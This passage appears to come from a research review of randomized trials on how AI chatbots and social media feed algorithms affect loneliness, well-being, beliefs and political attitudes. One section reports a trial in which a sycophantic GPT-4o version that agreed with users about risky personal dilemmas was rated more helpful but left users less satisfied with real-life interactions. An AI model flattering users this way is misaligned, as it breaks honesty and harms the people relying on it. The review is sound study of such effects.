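*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab with 981 participants. According to OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), participants used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and had personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. All nine of the resulting groups used ChatGPT, so researchers can use the trial to compare voice with text, but not to compare using ChatGPT with going without it.

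Fang and colleagues found that none of the assigned conditions had a main effect on outcomes such as loneliness, contact with other people and emotional dependence on the chatbot. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have turned to the chatbot more often. The trial can't separate these explanations because the researchers randomized the kind of use but let participants choose the amount. OpenAI's early account linked brief use of the voice modes with better well-being and prolonged daily use with worse, but that comparison has the same weakness.

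*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* describes a four-week trial by researchers at Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute. They made Llama 3.1, an openly available model, warmer or colder by adding or subtracting a pattern in its internal activity. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five levels of warmth, ranging from seeking friendship with the participant to being distant. Participants in every group talked with the model for 5 to 10 minutes each weekday, about personal matters or UK policy, so the trial had no group without AI.

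In the first session, people rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people came to like the cold models more. A developer who collected ratings only from first conversations would overestimate how much users continue to enjoy warmth. Over the month, warmth made no detectable difference to emotional health (0.00 SD, interval −0.05 to 0.05) or to a measure of loneliness and social connection (0.04 SD, −0.02 to 0.10).

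The topic of conversation did have a small effect on emotional health. At the end of the month, people who discussed personal matters scored 0.06 SD worse than people who discussed policy (interval 0.01 to 0.11). Every group had conversations with the AI, so this could mean that discussing personal matters with it does harm or that discussing policy with it does some good. To try to find out which, the researchers recruited another 1,506 people, who talked with the model once and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. Compared with them, people who had discussed personal matters all month were no worse off (0.01 SD), and people who had discussed policy were 0.09 SD better off. But the researchers recruited this group separately instead of assigning people to it at random, so the two samples may have differed from the start.

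*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial that randomly assigned 1,400 Americans to four groups. Each of three groups discussed personal dilemmas with a different version of GPT-4o in 12 sessions. One version agreed with users and supported their views, another stayed neutral, and the third questioned them. The researchers chose topics where agreement could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The fourth group had no assigned chatbot conversations and completed only the first and last surveys.

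Participants who talked with the sycophantic version rated the conversations as more helpful than the others did, and they felt better afterward. But they were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than people who talked with the neutral version (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 SD, adjusted p = 0.022). They didn't spend less time with other people, but they became relatively more inclined to take personal questions to the AI. A developer who looked only at the ratings would have favored the sycophantic version despite its effect on social satisfaction.

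The trial's main results compare the sycophantic version with the neutral one, rather than with the fourth group, which had no conversations. The 0.20 SD lower satisfaction with the sycophantic version could therefore mean that flattery lowered satisfaction, that the neutral version raised it, or both. The fourth group could help separate these explanations only for questions asked in both the first and last surveys. Its members also had no study task between surveys, and they may still have used other AI assistants, which the procedure did not block as the deactivation experiment did.

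UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a smaller trial with a clearer comparison. Researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text another student, chat with a supportive AI friend called Sam, or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. Chatting with Sam reduced loneliness no more than journaling did, though it left students in a less negative mood right after the conversation.

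Experiments on brief use have had more favorable results. The Stanford Social Innovation Review describes five in which AI companions eased loneliness about as well as human conversation and better than YouTube, video games or social media. These findings are compatible with the student trial if a chat eases loneliness for an evening but makes no difference two weeks later. The results also depend on what the comparison group does, since texting a fellow student, unlike watching YouTube alone, can start a friendship.

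### Beliefs, knowledge and opinions

Nearly all the outcomes measured so far concern feelings and social contact. Neither the deactivation experiment nor the trial by OpenAI and MIT measured political or other opinions.

The trial of warm and cold models, the longest with a clear result on beliefs, also asked participants about AI consciousness. After four weeks, people who had talked with warm models believed more strongly that AI systems really are conscious and have feelings, scoring 4.9 points higher on a 100-point scale than people who had talked with cold ones. Among people who had only one conversation, warm models made no detectable difference a month later (0.9 points). Repeated use can apparently shift a general belief that a single conversation leaves unchanged. But the researchers asked this question only at the end, so the warm models may have raised the belief or the cold ones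 may have lowered it.

Ibrahim and colleagues found that three weeks of sycophantic AI, compared with neutral AI, had no detectable effect on intellectual humility (0.01 SD) or on how favorably people rated themselves against the average person (0.06 SD, p = 0.26). In a separate study of 1,099 people, they tested whether a sycophantic assistant turns users against someone they are in conflict with. After one conversation, users blamed the other person no more than people who had talked with a neutral assistant did, and they were no worse at seeing the other side. This result may not apply to someone who complains to an assistant about her brother for a month, because those conversations accumulate.

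Trials of political knowledge include people who worked without AI, but these trials last only minutes. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked 1,147 people in Britain how much they agreed with true and false statements on climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Participants then spent a little under 20 minutes in total researching two of the four topics, chosen at random, and answered again. Some used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) and others used an internet search engine.

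On the topics people researched, the gap between their agreement with true and with false statements widened by roughly 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, compared with the topics they left alone. In the statistical model's units, this effect was 0.26 (interval 0.19 to 0.32), and using a chatbot instead of search added only 0.02 (−0.09 to 0.13). The title describes chatbots as just as effective as search, which is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports. The interval is consistent with chatbots being anywhere from a third less effective than search to 50% more effective. To demonstrate equivalence, the interval would have to fit inside the range of differences the researchers had defined in advance as too small to matter, but they report that it encloses that range.

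In the same trial, researching a topic moved people toward progressive views and away from conservative ones by 0.23 (0.13 to 0.33) in the model's units. The shift was about the same for people who used a chatbot and people who searched the internet, with a difference of 0.02 (−0.12 to 0.16). Talking with a chatbot therefore changed people's political views when compared with topics they did not research, but had no detectable effect when compared with internet search. The researchers point out that search engines now include AI summaries, so a search group today would no longer be a group without AI.

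In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey report two US survey experiments, on crime rates and vaccine safety, that compared people using ChatGPT, people using Google Search and people with no help. ChatGPT users learned more than people without help, but for the most part not substantially more than Google users. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in *PNAS Nexus* which found that even accurate AI-written summaries of history subtly shifted readers' social and political views.

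A trial of personal advice followed people for longer after a single conversation. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, and the comparison group discussed hobbies as a placebo, so no group went without AI. Two to three weeks later, 76 percent of those who had received personal advice reported following it, and 60 percent of the hobby group reported following some piece of advice from the chatbot.

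Some of the 76 percent might have done the same thing anyway, so the figure does not measure the chatbot's influence. Between 6 and 8 percent of people in every condition had markedly worse depression or anxiety symptoms by the second survey. The rate was the same in the hobby group, so the personal advice probably did not cause the worsening. Average well-being fell by 0.09 relative to the hobby group just after the conversation, but the difference had disappeared by the second survey.

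The evidence on beliefs is therefore thin. Trials that compare AI with no AI on factual or political beliefs last less than an hour, and trials that last for weeks mostly measure other things or compare one chatbot with another. Luettgau and colleagues, writing about politics in 2025, called field data on how chatbot use affects later attitudes and behavior "extremely sparse". Trials in 2026 have added much more evidence on loneliness and relationships than on beliefs.

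### Removing an assistant and introducing one

A deactivation experiment and an assigned-access trial estimate different effects, even if both are perfectly run. The participants differ, because those in a deactivation experiment are established users who chose to adopt the assistant and found it worth keeping. Their histories also differ. Someone who has relied on ChatGPT for two years may have stopped asking a colleague for help or lost practice at writing, and two weeks without ChatGPT won't fully undo that.

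The notation for potential outcomes can be extended to show this. Let Y(p, c) be a person's outcome, where p is 1 if the person has used assistants in the past and c is 1 if they are using one now. Removing an assistant from an established user and introducing one to a newcomer have these effects:

- Removal, with the sign reversed to give the effect of continued use: Y(1,1) − Y(1,0)
- Introduction: Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)

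To know how far assistants have changed an established user, a developer would need the difference between that person's present state and the state they would be in had they never used one:

Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) = [Y(1,1) − Y(1,0)] + [Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)]

A deactivation experiment estimates the average of the first bracket. It can't measure the second bracket, which is the effect of past use that remains after a person stops, because everyone in both groups has used the assistant before.

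Loneliness may ease within days when someone starts seeing more people, but opinions can outlast the conversations that formed them. Suppose the woman with the difficult brother rates her warmth toward him at 40 out of 100 after a year of sympathetic conversations with an assistant. If she gave the assistant up for two weeks, she would rate it at 42. If she had never used one, his behavior alone would have brought it down to 55. Stopping for two weeks would therefore reveal only 2 points of the assistant's 15-point effect. A deactivation experiment on people like her would find almost no effect, and a developer who used that result as the baseline would conclude that the assistant had barely influenced them.

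Assigning assistants to people who have never used one would capture the early part of that full effect, but *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* notes that such people are becoming hard to find. In the trial with warm and cold models, a third of participants had already used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year, so the trial gave them an additional chatbot rather than their first. Trials that assign an assistant also tend to use older models, whereas deactivation removes whatever assistants people are currently using. Ibrahim and colleagues, for example, ran their trial in early 2026 with a version of GPT-4o from November 2024.

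Researchers could get closer to the full effect by assigning access before people form a habit, for example among teenagers who have just reached the minimum age for an account, and following them for a year or more. They would have to persuade the comparison group to avoid AI throughout, while schools, employers and search engines increasingly build it in.

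## Switching a feed algorithm on or off

A platform can withhold a system from some of its users for years, which researchers struggle to do with volunteers. When Twitter (now X) introduced its feed algorithm in 2016, it randomly chose 1 percent of its users worldwide to stay on the old chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021) compared this holdout group, which still had nearly 2 million accounts active each day, with a random 4 percent of the other accounts. Those accounts had the personalized feed unless their owners opted out. The personalized feed moved up posts that the algorithm scored as relevant and added some from accounts the user did not follow.

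Huszár and colleagues measured how much the algorithm increased a political group's audience. If 30 percent of users with the personalized feed see at least one of a party's tweets on a given day, compared with 20 percent of the holdout group, the party's amplification is 50 percent. Between April and August 2020, the algorithm amplified all the major parties they studied in seven countries. In six of the seven, it amplified the largest mainstream right-wing party more than its left-wing counterpart. In Germany, the difference was not significant. The gap was widest in Canada, at 167 percent for the Conservatives and 43 percent for the Liberals. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones.

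However, the researchers found no significant link between party and amplification when they looked at politicians individually. Both results can be true because a party's total audience depends on how much its members' audiences overlap. Suppose two politicians from the same party each reach the same 10 of 100 users on the chronological feed, and the algorithm doubles each one's audience to 20. If both now reach the same 20 users, the party's amplification is 100 percent. If they reach two separate groups of 20, the party's audience grows from 10 to 40, an amplification of 300 percent. A company that checked only individual accounts could miss a partisan difference in what its users see.

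Later studies of Twitter found similar patterns. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, found wider exposure for right-leaning accounts in feeds collected after the company changed owners. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports an experiment in which the algorithm amplified emotional posts hostile to the other political side more than a chronological feed did. Users said these posts made them feel worse about that side, and they did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked for them.

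Huszár and colleagues measured what people saw but did not survey their beliefs. Because the holdout group had never used the personalized feed, a survey of both groups could have captured any influence that had built up over four years, including influence that would remain if the algorithm were removed. But the two feeds may have led different people to quit Twitter, which would make the remaining users harder to compare. Holdout users also saw posts shared by people whose own feeds were personalized, and Huszár and colleagues expect this interference to have made the measured differences too small. Twitter also used differences between the groups to improve the algorithm, so the treatment kept changing, partly in response to the experiment.

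### The 2020 feed swap on Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 US election, Meta and its academic partners tested how taking established users off the feed algorithm affected their attitudes. Guess and colleagues published the experiment in *Science* in 2023 as *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* According to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), the team recruited American adults through invitations at the top of their feeds, including about 23,000 people on Facebook. From September 24 to December 23, a randomly chosen group had a chronological feed while the comparison group kept the standard one. Participants answered up to five surveys and shared records of their activity.

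People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms, and they liked, shared and commented less. Some of them moved to other apps, adding about 2.2 hours on TikTok and 5.6 hours on YouTube over the whole study. The political mix on Facebook changed too:

- Content from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7 to 48.1 percent of what people saw.
- Content from sources on the other side fell from 20.7 to 18.7 percent.
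- The share from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds.
- Exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half.

On Instagram, the changes in untrustworthy and uncivil content were not statistically significant.

Despite these shifts, Guess and colleagues detected no effect on affective polarization, issue polarization, knowledge of the election or the news, or turnout. They suggested that three months might be too short, and that interference might have hidden an effect, since participants' friends still had algorithmic feeds and shared posts from them. The changes in content could also have offset each other. Less incivility might have calmed people while more untrustworthy news angered them, and the surveys would have measured only the net effect.

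### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

In a feed swap, the comparison group gets whatever algorithm the company is running at the time. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's feed around the election to make untrustworthy news less visible. If the changes took effect on election day, November 3, they covered 50 of the experiment's 90 days. The exact timing and effects of most of them are not public.

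Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 percent lower on Facebook's standard feed than on the chronological one. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of Facebook news views that were of untrustworthy news fell by about 24 percent in the months after the election. They argue that the experiment may therefore have made Facebook's usual algorithm look better than it is.

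A rough calculation shows how much of that gap the emergency measures could explain. If the share of untrustworthy content on the chronological feed is set at 100, the standard feed's share is 59. If the measures had cut the standard feed's share by 24 percent throughout the experiment, it would have been 59 / 0.76 ≈ 78 without them, still 22 percent below the chronological feed. The remaining difference would be larger if the measures covered only part of the period. But the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, and a surge of false election stories may have masked part of the measures' effect, in which case the correction should be larger.

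Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that the original paper, by Guess and colleagues, warned that its results might have differed under another ranking system. The warning did not mention, however, that the standard feed had changed during the experiment. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* makes the same complaint about Meta's collaborations with academics more broadly, noting that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures. *Science* ran an editorial alongside the criticism. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, the editorial said the measures may have affected the original paper's conclusions.

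The analysis by Bagchi and colleagues changes what the finding on attitudes means, because for much of the experiment Guess and colleagues compared a chronological feed with an algorithm that Meta had deliberately calmed. Nobody ran the same trial against the usual algorithm. Bagchi and colleagues studied only exposure, so their analysis does not show that the usual algorithm polarizes people.

### The X experiment

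*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to people's opinions when an algorithm is introduced, which neither Twitter's holdout nor Meta's feed swap shows. The experiment took place in the summer of 2023, when X let users choose between an algorithmic "For you" tab and a chronological "Following" tab. Because every user had this choice, the researchers could pay people to use one tab or the other without X's cooperation.

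The researchers recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month through the polling company YouGov. Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, 4,965 also completed the last one, about seven weeks later. At the start, 76 percent used the default algorithmic feed and 24 percent used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds with equal probability, regardless of which they had been using. Among people who began on the chronological feed, 580 switched the algorithm on and 626 stayed as they were. Among people who began on the algorithmic feed, 1,841 switched it off and 1,918 kept it.

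About 85 percent said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time. The figure was 89 percent in data from a browser extension that some participants installed.

The table shows each group's results at the end. Figures are percentages of people, except for policy priorities, which are average scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched off |
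|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Finds the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Has no positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Uses X no less than before | 76.8 | 82.1 | 80.5 | 78.9 |
| Follows conservative accounts | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

Switching the algorithm on raised the score for Republican priorities, such as immigration, crime and inflation, by 4.7 points (95 percent interval 0.7 to 8.7). It raised the share who found the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable by 5.5 points (0.8 to 10.2) and the share without a positive view of Zelensky by 7.4 points (1.8 to 13.0). Switching it off changed the same three outcomes by 0.9, −1.0 and −0.8 points, none distinguishable from zero.

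These are intention-to-treat effects. To guard against picking out chance results, Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 SD in the conservative direction (0.04 to 0.21). Switching it off moved the index 0.02 SD in the same direction, which was not a significant change.

As Bland and Altman pointed out about testing groups separately, one significant result and one insignificant result don't prove that two effects differ. If switching off exactly reversed the effect of switching on, the two effects would sum to zero. For the index, the sum is 0.14 SD, with an interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.24 calculated from the published figures, so the asymmetry is unlikely to be chance. For the question on Trump alone, the sum is 4.5 points, with an interval of about −1 to 10, so that question could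 not establish the asymmetry by itself.

Neither switch affected a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarization. The estimates were −0.004 SD for switching on and 0.002 SD for switching off, precise enough to rule out effects much beyond 0.04 SD. But this measure covers only 3,337 participants, 2,278 of them Democrats. The sample is too small to test this reliably, but the effects on policy views seem to come from Republicans and Independents. If so, the null result comes mostly from people whose policy views barely changed either. Well-being did not change.

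Dropout is a smaller concern here than in the ChatGPT deactivation experiment. About 22 percent of participants left between the surveys, and the rate was nearly the same for both assigned feeds. People who had to change feeds left slightly more often than those who didn't (22.7 versus 20.9 percent). The conclusions held when the researchers calculated how far selective dropout could have distorted them.

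The effect may still be smaller than estimated. Only 1,206 people began on the chronological feed, and the lower end of the interval for the index is a third of the estimate. One peer reviewer of Brady's *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), a feed trial on the smaller network Bluesky, wrote that field experiments on algorithms typically find effects on attitudes much smaller than 0.10 SD. The reviewer cited an earlier study of more than 17,000 people that found effects of 0.03 to 0.06 SD on affective polarization.

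### Do follows explain the asymmetry?

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the algorithm changes opinions partly by changing whom people follow:

1. The algorithm shows users posts from political activists they do not follow.
2. Some users like what they see and follow those accounts.
3. If they later return to the chronological feed, it includes the new accounts, so the activists' posts keep arriving.
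4. Their opinions stay where they are because the posts that influenced them are still there.

The data support the first step well. Participants with the browser extension recorded the first 100 posts they would see on each feed, for a total of more than 268,000 posts per feed. Activists wrote 21.5 percent of the posts on the chronological feed and 27.3 percent of those on the algorithmic one, while news organizations' share fell from 26.7 to 11.3 percent. The share of conservative posts rose modestly, from 14.6 to 17.1 percent, and liberal posts were about twice as common as conservative ones on both feeds.

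Randomized evidence also supports the second step. Among the 556 people who began on the chronological feed and shared their account names, those switched to the algorithmic feed ended up following more conservative activists than those who stayed on the chronological one, by 0.18 SD (0.05 to 0.32). They did not follow more liberal accounts.

For the third step, the researchers examined people's chronological feeds at the end of the experiment. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher (2.6 to 15.5) among people who had switched the algorithm on than among those who had stayed chronological. So someone who switched back after seven weeks with the algorithm would have found a different chronological feed from the one they left. People who had used the algorithm before the study and then switched it off did not go on to follow different accounts from those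 who kept it on, which suggests that people keep following the accounts they already follow.

The fourth step is the weakest. Nobody in the experiment had the algorithm switched on and then off, so the researchers never observed whether newly changed opinions survived its removal. The opinions in the table's second column come from people who still had the algorithm, and its posts could have influenced them directly, whether or not they followed anyone new. Opinions may also last without new follows, since someone who has concluded that a prosecution is unfair can go on thinking so without daily reminders. A trial could separate these explanations by switching the algorithm on for some weeks, switching it off, and removing the new follows for a random half of participants.

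People who started on the chronological feed had actively chosen to leave the default. They were slightly older than those who had stayed on it, used X more often, and were more likely to have a college education (63 against 56 percent) and to read hard news there. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other on such traits, and the asymmetry remained. They also found that people whose traits made them likely to choose the chronological feed did not react differently from others. But they acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could affect both which feed people choose and how they respond to a change. Randomization protects only the comparisons within each starting group, while the claim of asymmetry depends on comparing the two groups with each other.

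The averages in the table are what one would expect if the algorithm influences people fairly quickly and the influence lasts. After seven weeks with the algorithm, people who began on the chronological feed had moved close to the level of established algorithm users on all three political questions, and established users who switched it off stayed near that level. The same pattern might appear if the groups differed for other reasons and their levels happened to coincide. Because the algorithmic feed was the default, many people in the chronological group had probably used it before, so for them switching on was a return to the algorithm. Any lasting effect of that earlier use would already have been present in both halves of the group, and the experiment would have missed it.

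Outside experts who commented for Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) generally praised the design and mostly agreed on its limits. Walter Quattrociocchi, who studies data and complexity at Sapienza University of Rome, thought the results complemented Meta's. In his view, an algorithm that maximizes engagement will amplify whatever political content is already prominent, which was conservative on X in 2023 but could be different in another country.

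Even the effect on engagement can depend on timing. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a switch from X's algorithm to a chronological feed, treating people as followers of any account they had retweeted in the previous month. In about a third of the months, the chronological feed increased engagement, the opposite of what the Meta and X experiments found. A simulation that simplifies following this much can't overturn a field experiment, but it suggests that a single seven-week or three-month trial may fall in an unusual period.

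### What a null result from switching off can show

The Y(p, c) notation used earlier for assistants also applies here, with p for past use of the algorithm and c for current use. Taking the chronological group as people without past use, the two halves of the X experiment estimate the averages of:

- Switching on: Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)
- Switching off: Y(1,0) − Y(1,1)

As with experiments on giving up an assistant, experiments that switch off a feed algorithm don't measure Y(0,0), the outcome for someone who has never used it. Suppose established users average 50 on a scale of conservative opinion whether they keep the algorithm or switch it off. If they had never used it, they might have averaged 50 as well, or only 44, and the experiment would produce the same data either way.

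Guess and colleagues found that three months without Facebook's algorithm produced no detectable change in people who had already lived with it. This does not show that the algorithm had no political influence. The X result also does not prove that Facebook's algorithm had an earlier effect that persisted. On X, even switching the algorithm on left affective polarization unchanged, so lasting influence isn't needed to explain why switching it off on Facebook did the same. The outcomes that changed on X were views on particular policies and events. A polarization score can miss such changes because an equal shift by both parties in the same direction does not change the distance between them.

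Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the accounts people follow could also explain why some deactivation experiments found political effects but Meta's feed swap did not. Deactivation cuts people off from every account they follow, including those the algorithm led them to, whereas a chronological feed still shows posts from those accounts. This explanation fits the 2018 deactivation experiment better than the 2020 one, which found no clear effect on issue polarization or the vote.

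The length and strength of the change also matter. A trial that moved hostile posts up or down within X's feed shifted affective polarization, although replacing the entire feed with a chronological one did not. A chronological feed removes some influences and adds others, so a null result can't show that each part of the algorithm is harmless.

Researchers can avoid the problem of past influence by starting with people who are new to the platform, because their accounts carry no follows left over from an earlier algorithm there. For the Bluesky trial, Brady planned to have 1,600 Americans open new accounts and to randomly assign each person to an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed or a more balanced one. Northwestern University (2026) reports that in the eight weeks around the 2024 election, the engagement-based feed amplified hostile and moralized political posts. But as another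 referee objected, new accounts also lack the friends, colleagues and reputation that people have on a network they joined by choice, and the participants may have spent years with algorithms on other platforms.

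## Reordering or removing parts of a feed

A feed swap changes many parts of a feed at once. A narrower trial keeps the platform's algorithm and changes one part, such as the ads or the most hostile posts. The comparison group sees the ordinary feed.

### Meta's trials of reshares, like-minded sources and ads

The project that ran Meta's 2020 feed swap also tested three changes of this kind. According to Iyer, 14.6 million Facebook users saw an invitation, and the researchers divided the 193,880 who agreed to take part among several experiments.

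In the first experiment, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues removed all reshared posts from some users' Facebook feeds for three months (*Reshares on social media amplify political news*, 2023). Those users saw less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and spent about 5 percent less time on the site than the comparison group. The researchers detected no effect on polarization, trust in the media or belief in the election's legitimacy. Participants without reshares knew less about the news, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers weighted the sample to resemble Facebook's users as a whole.

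Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested whether "echo chambers" polarize people. For three months, they lowered the feed ranking of all content, political or not, from friends, groups and pages that probably shared the user's politics. This cut exposure to such sources by about a third, and most of the freed space went to sources with no clear leaning rather than to the other side. None of eight attitude measures changed detectably. One likely reason is that politics is a small part of Facebook, where posts linking to political news made up only about 3.9 percent of what American adults saw around the election.

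The third trial, *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, studied 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. For the six weeks before the election, Meta replaced all political ads in some participants' feeds with other ads. For another group on Facebook, Meta removed only the ads that campaigns had targeted using their own data, such as lists of supporters.

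None of the nine main outcomes changed significantly after adjustment for multiple tests. The confidence intervals rule out effects above 0.043 SD on political knowledge, affective polarization, issue polarization, participation and the perceived legitimacy of the election. People likely to see the most political ads also showed no significant change, except in how much they engaged with political content on the platform.

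The ads help explain this. The average Facebook user in the comparison group saw 23 political ads a week, but half saw about nine or fewer. Most presidential ads supported the party the viewer already favored, and 46 percent were meant to raise money, while 26 percent were meant to persuade.

An effect too small for this trial to detect could still matter to a campaign, because the ads were cheap. On Facebook, the comparison group saw about $1.39 more per person in presidential ads for their own side than for the other side. The interval for votes includes effects as large as 30 net votes per $1,000 spent, while an earlier study of television ads estimated about six.

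### Changing a feed without the platform's help

Meta could make these changes because it runs the platforms. Outside researchers can now do something similar by asking participants to install a browser extension, a small program that alters web pages in the way an ad blocker does. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking Social Media Feeds*, describe the steps on X:

1. The web page requests a batch of about 35 posts from X's server.
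2. The extension intercepts the reply before the page displays it and sends the posts to the researchers' server.
3. Software on that server scores each post, for example for political hostility, and puts the batch in a new order.
4. The extension passes the reordered batch to the page, which displays it as usual.

Scoring took about three seconds in the researchers' own trial. Users wait only when they first open the feed, because later batches load in the background as they scroll. The comparison group's posts should go through the same process, but the researchers should then discard the new order. Otherwise the treatment group's feed would be slower as well as different.

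Moving posts down is easier than moving them up, because the browser extension receives only posts that the platform's algorithm has already chosen. To show people more of something, researchers have to find suitable posts elsewhere. The method also works only on websites, not in phone apps.

### Hostile posts on X

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used such an extension on X during the 2024 presidential campaign. They had a large language model check political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility toward the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. A post that expressed at least four counted as hostile. Such posts made up about 11 percent of what participants saw before the researchers changed their feeds.

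*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, a 2024 preprint by Piccardi and colleagues, describes two parallel trials, each with its own comparison group, which 1,256 people finished. The participants were Democrats and Republicans whose feeds were at least 5 percent political, and the researchers asked them to use X every day and only on the website. In one trial, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed. In the other, with 529, it added hostile posts that matched the user's own politics, taken from other participants' feeds. Both trials lasted ten days, and the feeds changed only in the last seven.

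Participants rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The day after their trial ended, people who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.11 points warmer than their comparison group (95 percent interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who had seen more hostile posts were 2.48 points colder than their comparison group (0.17 to 4.79). Each result only just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance. But the trials had separate participants and both results went in the predicted direction, so chance is less likely to explain both results than either one alone.

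In short surveys that the extension also placed inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more rated it about 5 points higher. The final survey, which asked about emotions over the previous week, found no significant differences. Piccardi and colleagues did not follow participants after that, so the change in feelings toward the other party may have faded as well. About three quarters of participants said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

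The researchers detected no change in time on X or in the rates of liking and reposting.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

A much larger trial tested whether changes to a feed have similar effects over months and on other platforms. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) ran five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. Three came from a competition among research teams. The organizers chose the other two, which used software from Jigsaw, a Google unit that partly funded those arms. The trial's extension could add and delete posts as well as reorder them.

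The final sample was 9,386 American adults. Between 1,312 and 1,444 people saw each alternative ranking, and 2,729 people in the comparison group saw the platforms' ordinary rankings. These group counts include a few hundred people who never completed the first survey. Participants answered surveys when they joined, in the week before the election, and in January 2025. The polarization index combined how warmly people felt toward each party's voters with how comfortable they were having friends from each party. The experience index included questions such as whether people had recently learned something useful on a platform or seen content they considered bad for the world.

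In the table, negative numbers mean less polarization, worse experiences and less time. An asterisk marks p < 0.05.

| Ranking | Change to the feed | Affective polarization (SD) | Experience (SD) | Time on X (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves up posts and comments that show compassion, curiosity or reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 | 0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Does the same and moves down insults, threats and moral outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 | 0.48* |
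| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces the most political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | 0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51* |
| Add News | Adds posts from 95 reliable news sources of varied leanings | −0.044* | −0.068* | 0.19 |
| All five together | | −0.027* | −0.038* | 0.32* |

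The 95 percent interval for the combined effect on polarization, calculated from the published standard error, is −0.051 to −0.003 SD. The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other shrank by 1.5 points from an average of 40 on the 100-point scale, which is not significant by itself at the 5 percent level (interval −3.0 to 0.1). People seem to have become slightly warmer toward the other party and slightly cooler toward their own, though neither change was significant by itself.

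Most of the ten main outcomes that Stray and colleagues had registered did not change detectably, including well-being, empathy with the other party, support for political violence and knowledge of the news. The null results vary in precision. The interval for well-being, −0.04 to 0.03 SD, excludes a gain as large as the improvement in mood from leaving Facebook in 2020. The interval for news knowledge is much wider, at about −0.11 to 0.07 SD. News knowledge fell by 0.15 SD among non-Democrats but not among Democrats, so the average may also hide a difference between groups. This was one of 24 subgroup comparisons of survey outcomes, but the difference is large enough that chance is not an obvious explanation.

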